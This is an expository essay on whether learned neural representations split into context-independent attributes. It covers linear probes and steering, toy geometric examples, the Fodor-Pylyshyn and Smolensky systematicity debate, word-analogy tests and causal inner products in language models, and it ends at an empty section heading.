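# Whether Learned Neural Representations Decompose into Context-Independent Attributes

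## What it means for an attribute to be represented independently of context

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers the network computes internally. Each layer turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers called an activation vector and passes it to the next layer. In a language model, the list typically has several thousand entries, and a single entry seldom has a meaning a person could name. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many entries that correspond to an attribute of the input, such as the colour of an object in a picture, the gender of a noun, or the truth of a statement.

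Most methods for finding such patterns assume that an attribute has the same pattern wherever it occurs, so that "red" is the same pattern in a cube and in a ball, and "true" is the same pattern in a sentence about geography and in one about chemistry. Such an attribute is context-independent, where context means everything else that occurs with the attribute, including the object that has it, the other objects, and the preceding text. A researcher can find the pattern of a context-independent attribute once, on convenient data, and then read it or change it anywhere. If the assumption is wrong, a detector of false statements may work on few texts beyond those its builders tried.

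An activation vector with $d$ entries is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space. Moving in a given direction through that space can change many entries at once, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions.

A linear probe detects an attribute along a direction. To build one, the researcher collects activation vectors for labelled inputs and fits one weight per entry plus a threshold. The probe then compares the weighted sum of a vector's entries with the threshold. In steering, the researcher adds a vector, called the steering vector, to the activations while the network runs and looks for a change in the output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Principal component analysis, which also needs no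 labels, finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. Researchers often keep the first few as a summary and discard the rest. A feature is any unit that one of these methods finds inside the network, whether or not it matches an attribute.

### The additive model

The usual justification for these tools is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent attributes as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year alone. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, wrote the hypothesis as an equation:

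$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $z(x)$ lists the values of $m$ attributes of that input, and $a_i$, the $i$-th column of the matrix $A$, is the direction for attribute $i$. The vector for a picture of a red cube is the direction for red plus the direction for cube, plus the directions for whatever else the picture shows. Since $a_{\text{red}}$ is the same for every $x$, it does not depend on whether the picture shows a cube. Every attribute is therefore context-independent by construction under this model, and the empirical question is how closely a real network follows the equation.

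A plain sum also doesn't record which attributes belong to which object. A red cube beside a blue ball and a blue cube beside a red ball have the same list of attributes, so they get the same vector. Problems like this led Wattenberg and Viégas to ask, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), whether networks hold more than a "bag of features".

Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation is the equation above. Linear accessibility is the further claim that a linear probe can recover each attribute from the vector. If a researcher applies a probe with weights $b_i$ to the sum, the result is

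$$\langle b_i, f(x)\rangle = \sum_j z_j(x)\,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up. The probe should return $z_i$, so $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle$ should be close to 1 and the products with all other attributes close to 0. Whatever those other products contribute is interference. It follows that the direction for reading an attribute and the direction for writing it need not coincide. The probe for red has to lie nearly at right angles to the arrow for cube, but the arrows for red and cube may lean towards each other.

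The gap between the two parts matters most when a network represents more attributes than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This can work as long as only a few attributes, say $k$ out of $m$, are active in any one input. An unrestricted decoder can recover the attributes if the number of dimensions grows like $k\log(m/k)$. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need it to grow at least like $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million attributes with a hundred active at a time, which gives about 920 dimensions for an unrestricted decoder and about 20,000 for linear probes. A common length for an activation vector, 4,096, falls between the two. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures only indicate scale, but they suggest that a network could fit the additive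 model exactly and still hold attributes that linear probes misread in some combinations.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, on which some or many attributes are directions, from a strong form, on which all or nearly all are. He thought the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because even many successes with particular attributes are poor evidence about the rest. Lee and colleagues were less comfortable with the weak form. Findings that days of the week lie on circles and numbers on spirals count against the strong form, but a defender of the weak form can always reply that days of the week are not among the attributes it covers. Neither form specifies the inputs on which a direction must represent its attribute, and context-independence depends on this.

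### Four claims in one phrase

When a paper reports that a network represents colour linearly, the result behind the phrase may be any of the following.

- A linear probe can decode colour from the activation vectors of all the objects in the data.
- A change of colour, with everything else fixed, shifts the vector in the same direction for every object.
- A probe that learned colour from some objects reads it correctly in others.
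- An edit along the colour direction changes colour in the network's further computation and leaves everything else alone.

Two dimensions and four objects are enough to pull these apart. Suppose the activation vector has only two entries, $x$ and $y$.

| Object | Activation vector | $x+y$ | $x-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Red cube | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Blue ball | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
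| Red ball | (0, 4) | 4 | −4 |

The probe $x+y>3$ classifies colour perfectly, so colour is decodable. But changing the colour from blue to red shifts the cube's representation by (2, 0) and the ball's by (0, 2). These shifts are at right angles, and their average, (1, 1), matches neither.

A probe trained on the cubes also fails to transfer to the balls. A common training method puts the probe's boundary as far as possible from the training points on both sides, which gives $x>3$ for the two cubes. Both balls have $x=0$, so the probe classifies both as blue and gets one of two right, which is chance.

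Shape is represented differently in the same four vectors. Changing the cube to a ball moves the blue object's vector by (−2, 2) and the red object's by (−4, 4), which is twice as far in the same direction. A shape probe trained only on the blue objects also classifies the red ones correctly. So a network can represent one attribute in a reusable form and another in an object-specific form at the same layer, and a single verdict on the whole representation would be wrong about one of them.

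A researcher might instead fit the additive model and ask how much of the variation it explains. The best fit starts from the mean of all four vectors, (1.5, 1.5), adds (0.5, 0.5) for red or subtracts it for blue, and adds (1.5, −1.5) for a cube or subtracts it for a ball. For the blue cube this predicts (2.5, −0.5). The true vector is (2, 0), and the difference, (−0.5, 0.5), is the interaction, which the average effects of colour and shape don't explain. The squared distances of the four points from their mean add up to 22. Shape accounts for 18 of that, colour for 2 and the interaction for 2. The additive fit therefore explains 20/22, or 91%, of the variation, but nearly all of that is due to shape. The interaction, which is the part of colour's effect that depends on the object, is as large as colour's average effect.

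The first principal component also captures 20/22 of the variation here, but a different part of it. It runs along $x-y$, so it keeps shape and the interaction and drops the average effect of colour. On that axis the red objects are at 4 and −4 and the blue ones are at 2 and −2, so no single threshold separates red from blue.

To edit the blue cube's colour, we add the average shift (1, 1), which gives (3, 1). The coordinates now sum to 4, so the colour probe classifies the point as red. The difference $x-y$ is still 2, so a shape probe still classifies it as a cube. The edit looks clean on both probes, but the red cube is at (4, 0), and none of the four objects is at (3, 1). If a later layer identifies red cubes by checking whether $x$ exceeds 3.5, it will not identify the edited vector as one.

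The right angle in this example depends on the choice of coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) points out that an invertible linear change of the activations, combined with the inverse change in the next layer's weights, preserves the network's outputs but can change the angles between vectors. In the paper's test on a small digit classifier, the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors (a measure of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average while every prediction stayed the same. If $(x, y)$ in the example is replaced by $(x+y,\,y)$, the objects move to (2, 0), (4, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and the two colour shifts are now 45 degrees apart. A probe trained only on the cubes still tests whether the first entry exceeds 3, but it now gets both balls right. Many probes fit the two training points perfectly, and which one is learned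 depends on distances. Such a change of coordinates cannot make the two shifts equal or remove the interaction. Angles and transfer scores therefore need a stated coordinate system, and the "causal inner product" is one proposal for choosing it in language models.

### The cross-condition test

The best-known test of transfer comes from neuroscience. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained linear decoders on some experimental conditions, tested them on the others, and averaged their performance over all the ways of dividing the conditions. They called this average cross-condition generalisation performance. Ordinary testing on held-out data is much easier because it uses new trials from the training conditions. A companion measure, the parallelism score, compares the directions that separate the two values of an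 attribute in different sets of conditions. In the original coordinates of the cube-and-ball example, the score is 0 for colour and 1 for shape.

Two monkeys learned to respond to four images under two sets of rules, which switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Bernardi and colleagues called the current set of rules the "context", but here it is the attribute under test. They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Decoders identified the current rule set with an accuracy of about 0.9 from dorsolateral prefrontal activity 100 to 1,000 milliseconds after an image appeared. Cross-condition performance, which is a decoder's accuracy on combinations of image and rule set left out of its training, was at chance for the same activity. Just before the image appeared, activity in the same area represented the rule set in a form that did transfer across conditions,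 so the format changed within seconds.

An artificial network showed more clearly that an attribute can be decodable without being represented independently of context. The network had two hidden layers and learned to report, for handwritten digits from 1 to 8, whether the digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. At the second hidden layer, linear decoders handled all 35 splits of the digits almost perfectly, but only the two splits that the network had learned to report transferred across conditions significantly better than chance. Decoding alone would not have distinguished those two splits from the other 33.

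Bernardi and colleagues also found that when the monkeys made errors, cross-condition performance for the rule set dropped significantly in all three areas, by 0.07 to 0.11. Ordinary decoding dropped by a comparable amount, 0.05 to 0.07, but its uncertainty was about three times as large and the drop was not significant. The experiment therefore links errors to a loss of transferable structure, but it does not establish that ordinary decoding is less affected.

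A probe can also fail to transfer when an attribute adds the same shift in every context. Suppose that "French" adds (1, 0) to the vector of a text, "formal" adds (0, 1) and "question" adds (−0.8, 0.6). A probe trained on formal and informal statements will learn to test whether the first entry exceeds 0.5. A French question has the vector (0.2, 0.6), so the probe misses it, even though "French" still added (1, 0). Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this situation systematically. Their training data combined one attribute with a second and the second with a third, and their test combined the first with the third. Under superposition, a probe that was perfect on the training combinations could fail on the new one, even though the data were designed to follow the additive model.

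Success implies much about the geometry only if it is broad. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved a result for attributes with two values and linear probes that learn by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. They required the probes from every permitted training set to classify all combinations correctly, and to assign the same probabilities whichever training set they came from. Under those conditions, the vectors must split into one part per attribute, and the shifts for different attributes must be at right angles. Success from every training set matters because a probe can succeed from one of them without this structure. A colour probe trained on three of the four objects in the table, again with the boundary as far from the points as possible, classifies the fourth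 as blue whether it is blue or red. An experimenter who held out a blue object would therefore report perfect transfer, even though the shifts for colour have nothing in common.

### Reading an attribute and changing it

None of these tests shows that the network uses the attribute. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence supports, using a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But an earlier layer may be influencing both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations would not change the refusal. If replacing the activations changes the rate of refusal, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the experiment. This does not show that the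 layer holds *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work on new prompts designed to get past it.

The claim that an edit is clean is stronger than either, because it also requires everything else to stay the same. A researcher who steers for refusal and measures only refusal has no evidence on whether the model also became terser or began to refuse harmless requests. A vector can also produce the intended behaviour without matching the feature that other methods associate with the attribute. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* decomposed steering vectors into SAE features, covering 950 concepts and four steering methods at five layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The features for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. SAE features may themselves be wrong, so the safer reading is that two standard ways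 of locating a concept disagree almost completely here.

### Dimension is a separate question

It is tempting to treat "this attribute needs more than one dimension" as another way of putting "this attribute depends on context". They are independent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argued that language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Suppose that the same circle, in the same plane, serves for a sentence about a meeting and for one about a train, and that a seventh of a turn takes Monday to Tuesday in both. Then the day of the week is context-independent, although no single direction stands for it. A researcher who insisted on single directions would wrongly count it as a failure of reuse. (A curved shape that carries an attribute in this way is a manifold.)

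An attribute can also be confined to one dimension and still depend on context. Suppose the first entry of the vector encodes colour, with 0 for blue and 1 for red in cubes, but the reverse in balls. Increasing this entry from 0 to 1 then turns a blue cube red and a red ball blue. Averaged over the two shapes, the shift from blue to red is zero, so an analysis of averages would miss colour.

### Stating which claim a result supports

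Lee and colleagues argue in their survey that an experiment cannot answer whether the linear representation hypothesis is true, because results can differ in so many ways. The findings they collected support this. A small language model trained on records of the board game Othello seemed at first not to represent the board linearly, since probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. But probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% in the same kind of model, which showed that it did represent the board linearly, by whose piece was on each square rather than by color. Results also depend on the layer. The main mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer of a language model, whereas experiments mostly find that probing and steering work best in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. The data matter too. GloVe, an early set of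 word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of word analogies but under 30% of a larger one.

Lee and colleagues therefore proposed that a claim of linear representation must name a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, an attribute and a distribution of inputs $D$. It must also state whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. For formation, let $y(x)$ be the true value of the attribute for input $x$, let $\ell$ be a measure of error and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance fixed in advance. The model represents the attribute linearly if there are weights $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

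$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(W f_{M,l}(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

A model has formed a representation of an attribute if some linear readout recovers the attribute with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ over inputs from $D$. The model uses that representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output in the way that a change in the attribute should. Evidence of use requires an intervention, because a linear probe gives evidence only of formation.

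This makes the claim testable but does not guarantee context-independence. Colour in the cube-and-ball example meets the condition for formation without error, with $W=(1,1)$ and $b=-3$. The average over $D$ can also hide failures in a rare context. If 95% of the inputs are cubes, and red and blue are equally common, the probe $x>3$ is wrong only on red balls. Its error is 2.5%, within a tolerance of 5%, yet it cannot tell red balls from blue ones. A researcher who wants to claim that a model represents colour independently of the object has to choose $D$ to test that, report the error for cubes and balls separately, and keep some objects out of training. For a claim about use, the same edit has to work on all of these objects.

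## Smolensky's cup of coffee and Fodor's reply

Philosophers were arguing about context-independence before anyone could search a large network for features. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed to explain thinking with networks of simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought requires representations with reusable parts, and that such networks lack them.

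Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument started from systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. A person who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this with a "Classical" architecture, in which the mind operates on symbols much as a computer does. Both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one has all it needs to form the other. Classical rules also depend only on the form of an expression, whatever its subject matter. A rule that derives P from "P and Q" works for any P and Q.

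To show what networks lack, they compared two machines that both infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "A&B" appears, it also writes "A". The other has a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the symbol "A" is physically part of "A&B". In the network, the label "A&B" contains "A", but the node itself has no part that means A, and the machine would run the same way with different labels.

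They argued that spreading a concept over many units would not help. A network might represent a cup by a set of microfeatures, small properties such as having a handle. Having a handle may be part of what it means to be a cup, just as being unmarried is part of what it means to be a bachelor. But the phrase "is an unmarried man" is not part of the phrase "is a bachelor" in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

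A network could instead represent "John loves Mary" by the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This fails as soon as there are two clauses. If we add the features for "Bill hates Sally", the resulting set also fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", which is the same problem as the red cube and the blue ball. More specific features, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, would fix this, but then the network needs about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cited an estimate that English has roughly as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. They also noted that nothing connects "Mary-subject" with "Mary-object" except the spelling of the labels, so a network with such features has no common representation of Mary.

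They allowed that a network can have reusable parts if someone builds it to implement a symbol system. But then the theory of symbols would explain thought, and the network would explain only how the hardware runs the symbol system. Connectionism would therefore be either inadequate as a theory of thought or no alternative to the symbolic theory. *Systematicity redux* restates this dilemma and notes that it applies only if thought is systematic.

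### Subtracting the cup

Pylyshyn supplied the example that his opponents used. In a 1984 debate, he suggested that a connectionist could find the representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky, a connectionist cognitive scientist, worked through the example in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He imagined a network with units for microfeatures and listed six that might be active for a cup with coffee.

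| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The five remaining features represent coffee, but only as it is in a cup, since the liquid has the shape of the cup's inside and touches porcelain. Smolensky then asked why anyone should start with a cup. The same procedure applies to a can, a tree or a man with coffee, and he argued that each would leave quite a different pattern. He did not list these patterns, but coffee in a can is usually a dry powder, which may share only the smell with the coffee in the cup. Coffee on a tree is a fruit and shares none of the five features.

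Smolensky concluded that the pattern for a cup with coffee splits only approximately into a part for the cup and a part for the coffee, because a feature like "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the combination (an interaction, in the terms of the cube-and-ball example). He also concluded that the part for coffee changes with context. The coffee patterns have a family resemblance, and he thought their common features would lead a network to treat coffee similarly in different contexts. Patterns that are approximately the same would therefore do nearly the same job as identical copies of a symbol. *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain* (Smolensky, 1987) had similarly compared symbols in general to the concepts of Newtonian physics, which are approximately valid for phenomena that quantum physics describes more accurately.

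The example shows that a network could represent coffee in this way, but not that any network does. Smolensky chose the features, and his choice determines whether the remainder depends on the container. If the only features were "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and some properties of containers, the remainder would be the same for every vessel of hot coffee. A single subtraction also cannot separate coffee from its interaction with the cup, because the empty cup lacks both. Averaging the remainders from many containers would keep the shared features at full strength and reduce the container-specific ones to a fraction of theirs.

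### Multiplying fillers by roles

The coffee example leaves out what makes "John loves Mary" difficult, which is who does what to whom. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), gave a general method for representing this. It uses one vector for each filler, such as John, and one for each role, such as subject. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler vector $f$ by every entry of the role vector $r$, which gives a table of numbers called the tensor product. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

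$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Suppose that John is (5, 10), Mary is (10, −5), the subject role is (0.6, 0.8) and the object role is (0.8, −0.6). If we leave out the verb, which would have a role of its own, "John loves Mary" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}8&-6\\-4&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}11&-2\\2&11\end{pmatrix}$$

The same calculation for "Mary loves John" gives a table with rows (10, 5) and (5, −10), whereas a plain sum of the two filler vectors would be (15, 5) for both sentences.

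To recover the subject, the network multiplies the entries of each row by those of the subject's role vector and adds the products. The first row gives 11 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 5 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 11 × 0.8 = 10. The result is (5, 10), the vector for John. The object's role vector gives (10, −5), the vector for Mary. This step is called unbinding.

Unbinding is exact here because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Penn's *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* gives a weaker condition, linear independence, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The network then needs separate vectors for unbinding. If the subject role were (1, 0) and the object role (0.6, 0.8), unbinding with (1, 0) would return John plus 0.6 times Mary, while (1, −0.75) would return John alone. A space of $d$ dimensions contains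 at most $d$ linearly independent role vectors, so a network with more than $d$ roles cannot recover every combination of fillers exactly.

Fillers are context-independent in this scheme in that unbinding returns the same vector for John from every sentence, whatever his role. But John's contribution to the four activations depends on his role. It is (3, 4, 6, 8) when he is the subject and (4, −3, 8, −6) when he is the object. These vectors are at right angles, so a probe that learned to detect John among subjects might miss him among objects. Within a given role, his contribution does not depend on the other fillers, but recovering the common vector requires knowing the role.

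This resolves much of the complaint about "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object". Both are now products of the same vector for Mary and a role vector, and a thousand fillers with ten roles require 1,010 vectors instead of 10,000 unrelated features. Smolensky also defined the scheme recursively, so a filler can be a structure. In "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", each clause fills its own role, which keeps "loves" with John and Mary and "hates" with Bill and Sally. Nesting makes the representation larger, however. Binding a clause vector of four numbers to a role vector of two gives eight numbers, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size again.

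### Whether the parts are there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that these are not parts in the sense the argument needs. A Classical constituent is present whenever the whole is, as "John" is whenever someone writes "John loves Mary". But when the network in the example represents this sentence, its four units have the activities 11, −2, 2 and 11, and no group of units has John's pattern. The first 11 came from 3 + 8, but 5 + 6 would have given the same total, and what the unit does next depends only on that total. Fodor and McLaughlin held that absent parts cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why a network treats similarly structured sentences alike.

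They also wanted to know why thought *has* to be systematic. A designer can build a network that represents both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but can just as easily build one that represents only the first. A theory that permits both networks doesn't explain why no mind is like the second network.

The central idea of Smolensky's reply was to separate two levels of description. At the lower level, numbers spread through connections. At the higher level, the same process is described as the manipulation of symbolic structures. The constituents of these structures explain which function the network computes, even though only the units and weights are causes. McLaughlin (1997) answered part of this reply in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*.

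Suppose a network replaces each row $(x, y)$ of the table with $(0.96x + 0.28y,\; 0.28x - 0.96y)$. This turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", and it does the same for any other pair of fillers, including new ones. The network never unbinds John or Mary. The causes can be described using only the weights and the four activities. But the weights work for every pair because they exchange the two role vectors and leave the fillers alone, and it is hard to see how to explain this generality without mentioning fillers and roles.

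Smolensky held that the vectors encode Classical trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of an expression fit together. Fodor (1997) objected in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that a vector can encode a tree without the tree being present, and that an absent tree cannot explain what the vector does.

Fodor and McLaughlin were right that the network has no separate token of John. They seem to have asked too much in requiring one for an explanation, since the fillers and roles explain why the exchange works for new names. Their complaint about necessity is harder to answer, because nothing in the architecture favours the weights in this example over others that would scramble the sentence. But a Classical machine could also have a rule against writing "Mary loves John", so the complaint counts against both architectures unless some further assumption rules such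 machines out.

### What an experiment could decide

Measurement can settle whether coffee has the same representation in a cup and in a can, at least for a given layer of a given network. The experimenter carries out Pylyshyn's subtraction for several containers and compares the remainders. One can also test the tensor product scheme by estimating filler and role vectors from some sentences and checking whether they predict the activations for new combinations. Researchers have since found multiplicative binding of this general kind in trained models.

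An experiment can also test whether a part has effects of its own. In the example, subtracting (3, 4, 6, 8) from the activations and adding (6, 8, −3, −4) replaces John with Mary as the subject. If, across many sentences, this changes all of the network's later answers that depend on the subject and no others, then John's contribution has effects of its own. Fodor and McLaughlin could accept that result and still deny that John is a part of the representation, because the network never had a separate token of him.

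That disagreement is about what counts as a part, so further measurement would not resolve it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation (whatever inside the system carries the information) from its content (what it represents). They allow that a vehicle may be a direction across many units, and argue that no single level of description should be singled out as the real mechanism. A reader who agrees will probably side with Smolensky, but these premises are philosophical and do not come from the experiment.

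Experiments can partly test systematicity. A researcher could train many networks on sentences in which some names occur only as subjects, varying the starting weights and the data, and then test those names as objects. If nearly all the networks succeeded, training would reliably produce systematic behaviour. Whether this would meet the 1988 challenge depends on whether an explanation may appeal to training or must follow from the architecture alone. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that researchers had by then proposed quite a number of connectionist models as answers to the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether the models met it.

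Failure would not be decisive either, because, as *Connectionist Languages of Thought* points out, the language of thought hypothesis does not require complex symbols in every faculty of the mind. A network that did one task without reusable parts would refute only the claim that this task needs them.

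## Word pairs, named entities and steering vectors in language models

Pylyshyn's subtraction became an ordinary experiment once researchers could learn word vectors from large text collections. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". If this held in general, the shift from male to female would be the same for monarchs as for everyone else.

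### Word analogies

The standard test consists of questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" A program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman", and returns the word whose vector is at the smallest angle to the result. With the best vectors, the program correctly answered about 80% of the questions in the Google analogy test set, the first popular collection.

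That collection has only 15 relations, and 57% of its questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, compiled the more balanced Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations and 99,200 questions. The GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. The earlier figure of 75% for the Google set comes from Lee and colleagues, and the original GloVe study reported 71.7% with a similar amount of training text, but the BATS score is far below all three.

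The average conceals enormous differences between relations. These are some of the results for a second set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues computed from counts of neighbouring words:

| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plurals | student : students | 71% |
| Binary opposites | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
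| Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Whole and part | car : engine | 3% |
| Animals and shelters | fox : den | 0% |

GloVe did better on most relations, but the easy and hard relations were the same. The male-female relation, which made the method famous, scored 25%.

Word vectors may encode a relation even when an analogy test produces a wrong answer. When the test was "cherry" is to "red" as "potato" is to what, the result from the count-based vectors was typically "potatoes" instead of "brown", because another form of the same word was closer. According to *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, methods that learn a relation from many pairs at once do considerably better than methods that use one pair. A relation can therefore be decodable from word vectors even if its word pairs do not share a common shift.

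A correct answer can also mislead, because the program is not allowed to return any of the three words in the question. If "queen" is the closest remaining word to "king", a short shift in almost any direction will produce it. A better test compares the shifts themselves.

### Reading directions and writing directions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made that comparison in a modern language model and worked out what it implies for probes and steering. Such a model turns the text so far, $x$, into a final activation vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability that $y$ comes next is

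$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y')\big)}$$

Their basic unit is the counterfactual pair, two outputs that differ in a single attribute, such as "king" and "queen". They call two attributes causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because an English word can't be changed into French and Russian at the same time.

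"Gender is represented linearly" can then mean three things:

- In the subspace claim, the difference between the vectors of "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference for every other such pair. The lengths may vary.
- In the measurement claim, a linear probe on $\lambda(x)$ predicts the gender of the next word.
- In the intervention claim, adding a vector to $\lambda(x)$ changes the gender of the next word and leaves all separable attributes alone.

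The subspace claim leads to the measurement claim in one step. In the ratio of two probabilities the denominators cancel, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)=\alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the common direction and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The direction is the same for every pair, but $\alpha$ can differ between "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine", so the strength of the attribute may still depend on context.

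Changing an attribute is harder than detecting it, because the direction used to detect an attribute is usually the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a model represents four words as two-dimensional vectors.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king (0, 0) | roi (1, 1) |
| Female | queen (1, 0) | reine (2, 1) |

The shift for gender is (1, 0) in both languages and the shift for language is (1, 1) for both genders, so both attributes satisfy the subspace claim exactly. Adding (1, 0) to $\lambda(x)$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, as intended, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1, which moves the model towards French. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The reading direction for gender, (1, 0), therefore differs from the writing direction,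 (1, −1).

Park and colleagues connected the two with what they called a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which separable attributes are at right angles. It has the form $\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top M v$, and they proved that, given enough separable attributes, the same matrix $M$ turns each reading direction into the writing direction. To estimate $M$ they assumed that a random vocabulary word's language reveals little about its gender, and likewise for other separable attributes. This leaves a whole family of possible matrices, from which they took the simplest, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors (a table of how the entries vary together). For the four words above,

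$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\-4\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the writing direction (1, −1) at four times the length.

Researchers have to make some such choice, because a change of coordinates can alter the angles without changing any output, as in Cain's digit classifier. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude more generally that a probe and a shift are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$, a shift between two activations is also multiplied by $A$, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of $A$ to keep its outputs the same. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore assumes an inner product, even if the researcher doesn't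 mention one.

Park and colleagues tested 27 attributes, 22 of them from BATS, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each word pair, they compared the difference between the two word vectors with the average difference of the other pairs for that attribute. The differences lined up much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs for every attribute except "thing to part", which also did badly in the analogy tests. The French-to-Spanish direction, estimated from single words, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not.

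The edits used openings such as "Long live the", after which the model predicted "king". Adding the writing vector for gender made "queen" the most likely next word and, at the highest strength, removed "king" from the top five. In the plots, the log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed. But in the published list of most likely words, "Queen" ranks above "queen" at a strength of 0.1 and below it at 0.2, so capitalisation apparently did not stay completely fixed.

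### Why training might produce common directions

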